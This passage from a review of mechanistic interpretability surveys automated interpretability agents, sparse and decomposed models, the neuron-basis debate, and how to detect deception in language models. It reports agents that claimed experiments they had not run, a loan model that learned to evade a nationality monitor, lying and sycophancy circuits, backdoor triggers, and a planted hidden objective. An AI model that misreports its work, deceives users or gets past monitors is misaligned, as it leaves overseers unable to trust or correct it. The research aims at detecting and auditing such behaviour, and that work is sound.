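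Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately swapped the weights that determine what they write. The distance between two heads is the average change in the model's predictions:

distance = ½ (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they write)

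They then calculated a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a grouping fits these distances. It is close to 1 when heads are much nearer to their own group than to any other, and negative when many heads are nearer to a different group. The table shows average scores for each system's groups.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
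| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The human researchers' groupings of heads scored best on four of the five circuits, which the comparison with published explanations had not made obvious. But even these groupings scored low, so heads with the same published role are often not interchangeable. The test also checks only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could sort them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly.

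### Results with newer agents

More recent agents are much better at running experiments. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, checking results and revising. The researchers gave the system only the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers and left it to design its own test of each claim. Three human experts rated its work.

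| Part of the work | Mechanist's rating |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
| Running the experiment | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, scored roughly 9 to 13 percentage points lower than Mechanist. Mechanist was best at running experiments and worst at designing them, so progress on reducing coding errors seems to have outpaced progress on choosing the right test. It scored 67.4 percent on safety, compared with 90.3 percent on models that handle several types of media. All the claims came from published papers, so the test does not measure how often Mechanist would accept a false one.

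Mechanist has also produced new findings. It studied what happens when a model knows a fact but reads that someone believes otherwise, such as James, who is wrong about where the 2026 World Cup final takes place. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, disabling one attention head cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86 to 34 percent. Disabling three others cut accuracy on questions about the fact itself from 78 to 21 percent. The researchers call this a "mechanism theory of belief", but the experiments mainly locate the heads that matter and don't explain how those heads distinguish James's belief from the truth.

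*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared newer agents with experts on the narrower job of finding the sparse autoencoder feature that best represents a concept. The agents had to search a dictionary of 131,072 features by writing texts and seeing which features responded. To find a feature for Portuguese, for example, an agent needs texts in Portuguese and English texts about Portuguese, to rule out features that respond to the topic rather than the language.

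| | Overall score | Separating the concept from similar texts | Steering the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by experts | 85.6 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 90.1 | 31.5 |

The agents almost matched the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but their features were much less effective at making the model produce the concept. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agents could not try steering before submitting an answer, while some of the expert features came from a public list of features for steering. Still, the agents often misread their own measurements, which better tools alone would not fix. Benchmark scores rise with general ability (rank correlation 0.80), so newer models will probably narrow the gap.

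### Checking that explanations are true

Even if agents become as good as expert researchers, someone will still have to check their explanations. Experts make mistakes that their own experiments don't reveal, as the rival accounts of permutation networks showed. Equally skilled agents would make similar mistakes, and could produce explanations much faster than people could check them.

Software can easily catch some errors. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablation experiments when their code showed they had not. Tan's evaluation system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. But that system is also an agent, and Tan says researchers do not yet have the tools to evaluate such evaluators.

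Some experiments, like the spam test, run correctly but would have given the same result if the explanation were false. These are harder to catch because repeating them only confirms the result. A reviewer has to think of another explanation that fits the evidence and an experiment that would tell the two apart. HyVE did this part of the work least reliably.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that safety-relevant progress on automating interpretability is likely because software can verify whether the research is succeeding. It adds that simple forms of automation may help only with problems that have well-specified objectives. The record so far fits this argument, since the step researchers have automated most fully is localization, which software can score. Explanations have no comparable score, except in the very small networks where compact proofs work.

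Agents could also expose many bad explanations by using them to predict what a model will do on new inputs before running it. This works well for addition or choosing names, where researchers can generate thousands of new examples, but it would work less well for deception that appears only on inputs nobody thought to try.

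## Changing the model or the unit of analysis to make explanation cheaper

Agents could take over some of the work that researchers now do to explain models. Three other proposals would reduce the amount of work. One is to train models to have simpler circuits, another is to break a model's weights into parts with narrow functions, and the third is to return to studying single neurons, which much of the field had given up on. All three have produced parts that people can understand. An auditor also needs those parts to together explain something the model does.

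### Training models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many places.

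The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and for each one pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could do it. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the training text. The averaging that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small was less strict because it preserved whatever the name-choosing sentences had in common. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model made it much worse at the task.

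One task is to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, which determines the closing mark.

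This explanation covers the whole pruned circuit, down to individual weights. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have understood the circuit without prompts designed for the task.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

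| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] (wrong) |

The real model made both mistakes. Longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability that the researchers had not analyzed, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way. As with the "@@" marker in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the explanation led researchers to inputs on which the model fails.

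Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day explaining each of their three circuits, including experiments to check the descriptions. That is far less time than the other case studies took, but the team chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple. The bracket circuit is already less tidy. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the description omits have another 1,217.

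A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. It also reports that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a correct description of a weight on one task may be incomplete for another.

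The main objection is that nobody will deploy these models, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say that the method cannot fully explain frontier models, and that complex behaviors might not have simple descriptions.

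They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewarded the pair for still predicting text well when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

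These results show that the bridges can find useful directions for steering, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same nine connections, which an auditor of the dense model would need to know. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing computation by training bridged models only on text about a narrow subject such as deception. This is sensible, but it would require text that brings out the deception, and auditors may not have any.

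### Decomposing the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split an existing model's weights into simpler pieces instead of training a new model. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders decompose activations, which are the results of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that decomposing activations makes it hard to relate an explanation to the weights that do the computing, or to predict what the model will do on different kinds of text.

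Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. If a token's input has nothing in the direction v, the subcomponent does nothing, and researchers can remove it for that token without changing the model's output. The matrix can be split into more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method still works if the model stores overlapping features.

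There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. VPD looks for a split in which the pieces add up to the original weights, each piece is simple, and as few as possible are necessary on any input. It also requires that the model's output stay the same when researchers remove any combination of the unnecessary pieces, in whole or in part.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose that, of 20 supposedly unnecessary pieces, ten each add 1 to a logit and ten each subtract 1. Removing all 20 leaves the logit unchanged, and removing a random selection typically changes it by about 2. Removing only the ten positive pieces lowers it by 10, which shows that the pieces were active but canceled out. An earlier version of the method tried random removals, while VPD searches for the most damaging ones during training. Wang and colleagues' circuit likewise failed its completeness test only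 when they searched for the worst sets of heads to remove.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but gave a better trade-off between using few components and reproducing the model's output. They were also less prone to feature splitting, in which a decomposition breaks one concept into several narrower ones.

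The results for attention are more distinctive, because attribution graphs cannot show why a head attends where it does. Researchers using VPD found pieces of the attention weights with specific functions, and these typically spanned several heads. For example, one pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". Analyzing each head separately would have shown only fragments of these computations.

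The researchers also traced how subcomponents work together when the model predicts a gendered pronoun, such as "his" or "her", and when it closes a bracket. In what they call a proof of concept, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected.

Of the three proposals, this one most directly addresses whether separate explanations can be combined into an account of the whole model. Attribution graphs are hard to combine because each is specific to one prompt. If unnecessary pieces really can be present or absent in any combination, an explanation of one prompt does not depend on what researchers removed to get it, and explanations of many prompts should combine into such an account. Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet produced one, even for a four-layer model.

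There are also reasons to doubt that the approach will work on much larger models. The search for damaging removals only approximates checking every combination. The method also assumes that a network has separate mechanisms and uses only some of them at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Someone still has to work out what the pieces do together, which was the laborious step in every earlier case study.

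### The case against superposition

If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is called superposition, researchers have to untangle the concepts first, usually by training a second network. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this step is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the first researchers to argue for superposition.

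The essay revisits InceptionV1, an image-recognition network known for a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researchers who first studied the network could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the neurons had been hard to interpret because the network had too few of them, these changes should not have fixed the problem.

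Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Under superposition, a small network should put more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Instead, neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, which larger versions divided among several neurons. This is good evidence about one family of image networks, but it does not establish what happens in language models.

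The essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. It treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate units, called poles. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of an older model's neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

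Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and considers it much less worrying than arbitrary packing.

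That may explain how the neuron came to be this way. But someone who knows only that the neuron detects "iy" will not predict that it responds to "do it yourself", whether or not the connection is arbitrary. A rater who is free to look for such connections will also find fewer neurons with unrelated functions. Predictions are therefore a better test than the 90 percent figure.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

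Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They had agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only these descriptions, another language model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to reject than text on a closely related subject.

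In a second, harder test, the language model used each description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the network repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. These are successes at prediction, but they concern one neuron at a time, and mostly its strongest responses.

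The weaker responses seem to matter less. For each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts the model chose, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all their influence, but some had several unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that neurons seemed confusing because researchers looked at what activates them rather than what they contribute. A neuron always writes the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, which connects two topics that otherwise seem unrelated.

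Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

### Using neurons to find hidden behaviors

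Neurons would save auditors the most work if they were useful without further training or labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap test this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They had a Claude agent or a simple search choose neurons based on what activates each one and what it writes, then used those neurons as detectors and steering tools.

The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. An auditor who already has good examples would therefore do better with a trained classifier. Neurons are more useful when nobody has collected examples yet, which is likely for an unfamiliar kind of deception.

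The experiments most relevant to auditing involve finetuning, additional training that changes a model's behavior. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. The finetuned models included some with backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger, and some in which narrow training had caused broader misbehavior. The comparison helped find the neurons behind the new behavior, and they used it to build methods that detect the behavior from the weights.

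Unlike the circuit methods, working from weights does not require prompts that produce the behavior, which is a large advantage. But it does require a copy of the model from before the finetuning, so it would not reveal a tendency that both versions share.

Analyzing neurons also helped explain "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous information. Shone and Dunlap tested models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. An auditor who only asked these models questions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

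None of these applications requires a complete explanation of the behavior. A neuron can be a good detector of harmful text even if nobody knows what the rest of the network does with its output. Neurons therefore take little work to use, but the safety results are weak evidence that exhaustive reverse engineering has become easier.

### How many neurons an explanation needs

The essay drew sharp replies, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too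 far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Combinations matter a lot if each token needs very many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within the 2.9 percent rise in loss. The table shows results for families of dense models.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
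|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, which supports Goodfire's description of them as sparse. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number needed rises about twentyfold, and that number determines how much there is to explain. At one second per neuron, reading the labels of 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token.

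*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject, and that circuits made from neurons are as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features. In a reply on *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), J Bostock makes the related point that clean neurons would let researchers trace circuits without first training transcoders. This would save work and remove some of the approximation error.

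Even perfect labels for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues could name a rule for most of the neurons that matter to arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, but the rules were not enough to predict the model's mistakes. Neurons are also found only in the MLP layers, while the known parts of GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit are all attention heads, so neuron labels would have left most of that circuit unexplained.

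The choice of text also affects all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in new situations and asks what text Goodfire used. The post proposes testing neurons on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, tokens known to cause odd behavior, system prompts, and jailbreak attempts. It also suggests that an explanation should help you predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt alone would.

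A good average over ordinary text can hide failures in the very cases an auditor cares about. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, so a 2.9 percent rise adds 0.058 per token. If the whole rise came from one token in 100, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the right token about 330 times less probable. The neurons researchers had dismissed as too weak to matter would then be essential for predicting those tokens. Nobody has shown that the loss is this concentrated, but the average alone doesn't rule it out.

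## Which behaviors to study if the aim is to detect deception

Even if circuits become easier to explain, auditors will still have to choose which ones to study. Angelou and Smith (2025) argue in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* that researchers might not recognize a circuit for deception if they found one, though it seems the obvious choice. Deception is defined in terms of beliefs and goals, while researchers describe circuits as algorithms, and there is no accepted rule for translating between the two.

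### From algorithms to beliefs

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Strategic deception involves beliefs and goals. A deceiver says something because of what it expects the listener to believe as a result.
2. Mechanistic interpretability describes algorithms, such as a head that copies a name.
3. A belief or goal may not correspond to any single part of an algorithm.
4. Researchers could therefore know a great deal about a model's circuits and still be unable to tell whether it is deceiving anyone.

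The first premise does not require models to have beliefs the way people do. Angelou and Smith attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior, as when someone says a chess program wants to protect its queen.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Sometimes a single variable does match a mental state. The best-known example is the direction that controls refusal in chat models, which researchers can use to read whether a model has "decided" to refuse. But a belief might also consist of several simpler states, or a model might represent the same fact differently depending on how someone words the question. There may even be no part of the model that matches the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered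 attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program doesn't need a variable for them, because the search finds each one separately.

A commenter on Angelou and Smith's post objected that researchers can make progress on particular mental states without a general theory, as they have with refusal. Smith largely agreed, but warned against assuming that every state has a convenient direction in the model's activations. The commenter also suggested a simpler target: detecting when a model believes one thing and says another. The commenter's reasoning was that catching every such lie would also catch strategic deception, without anyone having to identify the model's goals. Smith replied that a model might store in readable form that Paris is in France, but store nothing about whether a safeguard is adequate. It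 might also tell people what they want to hear without keeping track of whether it is true. And a model can mislead people with true statements, which a lie detector would miss.

The argument does not rule out a deception detector. Smith accepts that a probe trained on labeled examples might work without any theory of how beliefs relate to algorithms. But someone has to label the examples, which requires judging what the model believed.

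### One false answer, three causes

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is really Canberra. The table shows three possible reasons.

| Situation | Does the model represent the right answer? | Does its reply depend on what the user will believe? |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the model to lie | Yes | No |
| The model learned the wrong answer in training | No | No |
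| The model is playing a quiz against the user and wants the user to get the question wrong | Yes | Yes |

Only the quiz involves strategic deception. A user who asks for a lie knows that the answer is false, and a model that learned the wrong answer is mistaken. One way to tell the cases apart is to tell the model that the user has already looked up the answer. The quiz player would have no reason to say "Sydney", but the other two models should still say it. Smith and colleagues describe a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly skeptical, it is probably whining out of habit rather than to change what the owner believes.

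Even the quiz could be ambiguous, because the model might treat it as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from a published honesty test, in which it plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini lied, but it also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention". When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to persuade it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

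A circuit that replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" might be the same whether the user asked for a lie or the model lied to win a quiz. Researchers who studied only the requested lie could explain the replacement correctly and still not know what would make a model deceive someone without being asked.

### What makes a good target

Since deception is hard to label, researchers could study behaviors that are easier to identify and that deception depends on. Angelou and Smith suggest several, including pursuing long-term goals, hiding one's reasoning, and modeling the world, oneself and the user. Planning and evaluation awareness also fit on this list.

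A good behavior to study should occur in deployed models, so that an explanation applies to systems people use. Researchers should be able to check whether the behavior occurred, as they can with addition. The model should use the same mechanism in many situations, because each explanation takes a lot of work. Deception should also require the behavior, so that an auditor could rule out deception in an answer by showing that the behavior was absent. Finding the behavior would prove much less, because honest answers can involve it too. For example, a model has to track what a user believes to deceive them, but a good teacher also tracks what a student believes.

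This table applies the criteria to five behaviors that researchers have studied mechanistically. The ratings are rough.

| Behavior | In deployed models? | Easy to check? | Used widely? | Required for deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying when told to | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Refusing requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recognizing known people and things | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Often |
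| Responding to a planted trigger | Not normally | Yes | No | No |
| Tracking what someone else believes | Yes | Yes, in stories | Yes | Yes |

### Lying

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B with prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Chat models process a few formatting tokens between the question and their reply, and Llama computes its lie at those tokens. The researchers found this by setting parts of the model to zero and scoring how well it still lied. The formatting tokens receive information about the subject of the question around layer 10 and about the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The last token receives the result around layer 13. The same pattern did not appear when the model told the truth.

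Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads cut lying from over 90 percent to about the model's rate of honest mistakes, which was below 10 percent on these questions. In a separate experiment, steering raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent, although the prompt still told the model to lie.

This account is much less complete than the account of how GPT-2 small chooses names. Huan and colleagues located the heads but did not establish what each one computes. Some heads may only pass on the instruction to lie, and removing those would restore honesty without revealing much about lying. However, steering also made a simulated salesperson more honest, though it usually sold less, so the direction seems to influence lies that nobody asked for. *Representations in Motion* (2026) also tests lying that a prompt rewards but does not request. In its experiments, patching one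 head at a time had the strongest effects in layers 13 to 15.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether models that agree with a user's false belief, a habit called sycophancy, recognize that the belief is false. Pandey ranked the attention heads of 12 open models by how much their output differed between true and false claims, once using isolated statements and once using claims made by a user. In the median model, 67 percent of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in a small Gemma 2 model raised its agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy on isolated statements, which went from 69 to 70 percent. A model that repeats a user's mistake may therefore have registered the mistake.

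The signal also remained after retraining. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B but agreed with false claims 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for Llama 3.1. Even so, 51 of its top 72 heads were still shared, down from 57 in Llama 3.1. An auditor might therefore be able to find the signal even after training has suppressed the behavior.

The Gemma model must have another way to recognize falsehoods, though, since it judged isolated statements just as well without the shared heads. In the 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the heads' output with an average no longer showed that they were necessary. Pandey uses "lying" only for a signal that separates true from false statements, and makes no claim about intent.

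Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, came closest to studying a model that misleads people to reach a goal. They put four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception without asking for it, such as bluffing at cards, selling a car with hidden defects, and giving investment advice on commission. They generated 50 continuations after each of several selected sentences in a model's written reasoning and counted how many ended in deception. If 10 of 50 ended in deception before a sentence and 30 of 50 after it, that sentence raised the rate from 20 to 60 percent. They called any rise of more than 30 percentage points a commitment to deceive.

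They then used only the card game to choose between 0.8 and 8.3 percent of the attention heads in each model. Patching in those heads' activations from an honest continuation made the words of the deceptive sentence 31 to 77 percent less probable in the other four situations. Patching random heads usually had less than half the smallest of these effects. In one model, a brief steering intervention with the same heads reduced deception from 63 to 52 percent.

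Attention heads chosen in a card game also matter when a model sells cars, which is encouraging, but the study does not explain what they compute. It also labels actions rather than intentions, so in a maze game any advice that leaves the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake about the route. An auditor who can read the models' text might not need to examine the heads, because the text often revealed the deception. A majority of human readers predicted deception in 26 percent of cases before reading the decisive sentence and in 79 percent after reading it.

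### Refusal, recognition and triggers

Refusal is the best test of whether a mental state can match a single variable, but the evidence has become more complicated. *Minionese* (2026) reports that researchers in 2025 found families of directions that control refusal, not just one, and a separate direction for recognizing that a request is harmful. A model tricked into answering may still represent the request as harmful.

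Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, divided refusal into stages in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as asking how to make a "bomb" or a "model". Some attention heads, which they called "detection heads", attend more to the word when it is harmful. Later neurons and "refusal heads" push the model towards refusing. To test whether the detection heads affect the refusal heads, they patched the detection heads' output from the harmless prompt into the harmful one. In five models, this removed 20 to 35 percent of the difference between the two prompts in the refusal heads' contribution. The reverse patch reproduced 39 to 71 percent of it. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7 and 18 percent, so much of the signal there probably reaches the refusal heads by another route.

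Strengthening all these components made the models safer under attack, but five of the six also refused more harmless requests. The account is useful for changing refusal, but deception does not depend on refusal, and a model that refuses is usually open about not helping.

Recognizing people and things is more relevant, because a model can only hide a fact that it knows. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppress these default features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for an invented person, the model made up an answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a direction shared by "I don't know" answers and safety refusals. An auditor could not use this direction alone to tell whether a model lacks an answer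 or is withholding it. According to the paper, the attention heads it associates with the direction are also not a complete circuit.

Backdoor triggers are easy to check because whoever planted the trigger knows when the model should misbehave. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. But such a model has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Explaining how it detects her name would reveal little about a model that decides for itself when a lie would work.

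### Tracking what someone else believes

Belief tracking meets the criteria best, and researchers have also explained it more fully than the other four behaviors. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) studies how Llama 3 70B answers questions about short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee", but if it is about Bob's belief, the answer is "unknown" unless the story says that Bob can see what Carla does.

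The model answers the question about Carla in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At each drink, it stores the markers of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their markers to find the marker of the matching drink, which is "second".
4. It uses that marker to look up the word "coffee".

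The researchers tested the last two steps with a second story, which reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. The right answer to this story was "tea", its first drink. They patched the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. If the activation contained the word itself, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the marker "first", the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story. Patching layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", which is wrong for both stories, and patching layers after 56 produced "tea". The explanation deserves some confidence because it predicted this odd mistake and the layers where it stops.

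When the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model seems to create another marker at that sentence and use it later to retrieve information about her. Patching in the sentence from a story where Bob can see her changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Patching both worked from layer 10 onward, which suggests that the model connects the sentence to the question and answer tokens between layers 24 and 31.

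Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the model retrieves, partly because their stories had only two characters. This gap matters because the four steps above look like general bookkeeping, which the model could also use to answer a question about who filled which cup. The visibility step is more specific to beliefs, but it is also the least understood. The main experiments used only 80 stories that the model answered correctly. They show where information is stored but don't identify the heads that move it. The researchers do report similar results for two other models, one with 405 billion parameters, and for a second set of stories.

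For an audit, the biggest limitation is that the questions are directly about a character's beliefs. A deceptive model would have to track the user's beliefs without being asked, and use them to choose what to say. Researchers could look for the same markers in a model that is selling a car to a poorly informed buyer. If the model relied on these markers, their absence from an answer would be evidence of honesty, provided the model had no other way to track beliefs.

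### Models that researchers train to deceive

To test a detector, researchers need examples of deception, which they often create by training models to deceive. Smith and colleagues doubt that these models resemble ones that would deceive on their own, because ordinary finetuning shapes a model's behavior more directly than its beliefs or goals.

One example is a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may just have made it more likely to use harsher wording for those applicants.

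Researchers can also train a model on invented documents to give it a false belief, then train it to conceal that belief. But they have to check that the model holds the belief, and concealment makes this harder because they can no longer just ask the model.

Researchers can study cases where a model writes that it intends to deceive, but a detector tested only on these may just detect writing about deception. They can also study misbehavior that arises without special training, such as cheating on programming tasks. These examples aren't artificial, but it is often hard to tell why the model cheated.

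Models deliberately trained to deceive are still useful because researchers know what they trained them to do. But Smith and colleagues point out that a detector that works perfectly on strategic deception could fail on such a model if its lying is only a reflex. A detector's success or failure therefore means little until researchers know which kind of model they have. They can start by telling the model that its target already knows the truth and seeing whether it still lies, which is far less work than explaining a circuit.

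## What alignment audits have used in practice

AI companies already audit their models without a full explanation of deception. Their auditors talk to the model, search its training data, and read or change its activations. Some of these methods came from circuit research, but none of the audits described here depended on a complete circuit.

### A hidden goal that researchers planted

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an auditing game in which a red team trained a model to have a secret goal and several blue teams tried to discover it.

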